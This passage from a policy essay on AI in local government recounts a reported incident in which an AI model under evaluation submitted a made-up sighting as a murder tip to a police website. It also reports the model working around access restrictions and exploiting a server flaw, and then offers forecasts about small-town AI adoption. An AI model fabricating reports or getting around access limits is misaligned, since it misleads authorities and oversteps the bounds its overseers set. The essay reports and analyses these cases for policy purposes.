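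That leaves the caseworker, the only person who can read the file. Nothing done at earlier stages can replace that reading, and the caseworker has little influence over those stages. Staff assigned to govern AI are sometimes not much better placed. Johnson and colleagues found that in some cities these staff often lacked basic information about the AI their coworkers were using.

### A risk that no buyer's rule reaches

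At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip contained a made-up sighting of a person who matched the description near the street named on the page, and a request for the police to get in touch.

The police had not bought the model, and no one in the department was using it. Anthropic was having it make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms, according to the company's report, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

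The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police on October 7, nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable."

Anthropic disclosed the tip two days later as one of several cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some cases involved websites run by federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, and for Philadelphia that seems right, because people also send the police false tips and this one led to nothing.

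Every control a local government has begins with its own purchases or its own staff. The false tip belongs to none of the five routes, so the coverage calculation would not include it, and a city with a perfect AI policy would still have received it. The measures that followed came from Anthropic, which cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and said it was modifying the model's training, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

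In a related case, *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that a State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, and that this prompted the first action of a new federal AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The task force told AI laboratories to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A reporting duty could help a police department learn of a false tip in days instead of months, if the laboratory notices the tip and someone passes the news on.

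It is less clear how firmly Washington will press. When the White House announced an executive order and an industry accord on September 29, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). President Trump called the agreement the companies signed "morally binding," which does not mean it is enforceable.

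A reporting duty on laboratories would also miss agents that other people run. A landlord's agent might file 50 plausible but false complaints about a rival's buildings. At half an hour each, checking them would take the borough secretary 25 hours. The town can protect its website with spam filters and tests that block automated visitors, but strict tests would also block a resident whose own AI agent is filling in a permit form, and could block some people with disabilities. It would be safer for a small office to phone the sender before acting on any serious complaint, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

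### Five predictions

Research on how policies and technologies spread, together with the routes by which AI arrives, suggests some testable forecasts. The probabilities are rough judgments.

The newest baseline is a survey of Wisconsin city and village leaders by the Whitburn Center at the University of Wisconsin–Oshkosh, summarized in WisBusiness' *Local government leaders report limited AI usage* (2026). About 49 percent of respondents used AI occasionally, 16 percent frequently, 21 percent rarely and 13 percent never. Few had policies to govern it. Of the 579 places contacted, 92 (16 percent) responded, so these figures probably overstate use.

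**AI use will stay ahead of written policy.** There is about a 75 percent chance that by December 2028, in states that don't require local governments to adopt an AI policy, at least three-quarters of places with fewer than 10,000 residents will use AI at least occasionally and fewer than half will have a written policy on it. Use will spread faster because anyone can open a chatbot in a minute, while a policy has to be drafted and put to a council vote. This forecast would be wrong if a survey with a proper random sample found policies in half or more of these places, or at least occasional use in fewer than three-quarters.

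**Small towns will probably not be far behind cities in everyday AI use.** There is about a 60 percent chance that, by the end of 2027, the AI-written share of council minutes in towns under 5,000 people will be at least half that in cities over 100,000. Village clerks can use free accounts, as city employees can, without going through a purchasing office.

The Wisconsin survey gives some reason to doubt this one. Places that used AI occasionally or frequently had an average population of 7,403, compared with 2,279 for the others. But only about 60 respondents were in the first group, so a single city of 300,000 among them would produce nearly the whole gap. Comparing medians would be more informative.

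Minutes are a good place to look for AI use because they don't depend on anyone answering a survey. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) tried the method on 3,068 public documents from ten national sources in the United States and China, using Pangram, a commercial program that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote. The estimates were close to zero in 2021, before chatbots were common. By 2026, four of the ten sources had statistically significant signs of AI writing, and the average American document was an estimated 5 percent AI-written, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 11 percent.

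The method would detect the use of free accounts, which leave no purchasing record, but it has weaknesses. Writers can disguise AI text, and detectors do worse on unfamiliar kinds of document, which may well include village minutes. Pangram also helped fund the study. Larger cities may use meeting software that drafts minutes automatically, so a researcher would need to ask which tools each place has. Many small towns don't post their minutes online, so the researcher would have to request paper copies.

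**Vendors will influence when small governments get AI in their core software more than neighbors will.** By the end of 2028, small governments that share a vendor for accounting, permits or records will get their first AI feature in that software at about the same time, even if they are hundreds of miles apart (about 80 percent likely). A vendor can switch a feature on for every customer, and a borough is unlikely to change vendors over it. In the adoption-probability model, the share of a vendor's other customers with the feature should therefore have a larger coefficient than the term for neighboring counties. The prediction fails if neighbors with different vendors start within a few months of one another while customers of the same vendor start over a span of years.

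By the end of 2027, among Texas cities under 10,000 people that use an AI system requiring a public notice, more will have completed the state's annual AI training than will have posted the notice (about 85 percent likely). The likely reason is that a city can lose a grant for skipping the training but faces no fine for skipping the notice. The FBI's data rules and free .gov addresses suggest the same pattern among earlier standards. Anyone could test the forecast by checking the websites and requesting the training records of 200 such cities chosen at random. If notices were as common as completed training, the penalty would matter less than it appears to.

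**Small governments will probably get AI agents before they have rules for them.** There is about a 60 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, at least a quarter of local governments serving fewer than 10,000 people will have software in which an AI agent can act on its own, such as by sending a message or changing a record, and that most of those governments will have no written limit on what the agent may do. Current use is much more basic. Among the Wisconsin governments that used AI, 58 percent used only general tools that help staff with tasks like drafting emails, and 13 percent had a public-facing application such as a chatbot. But a town can get an agent through an update to office software it already has, without choosing to adopt one.

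The Urban Institute, a research organization in Washington, released a playbook on AI agents for state and local leaders in September (Levinson, 2026, *Urban Institute releases guidance for state and local agentic AI adoption*). To use it, a town clerk would have to know about it and have time to adapt it. The forecast would be wrong if fewer than a quarter of these governments had such software, which would suggest that vendors were holding agents back or towns were switching them off. It would also be wrong if most of the governments with agents had written down what the agents may do.
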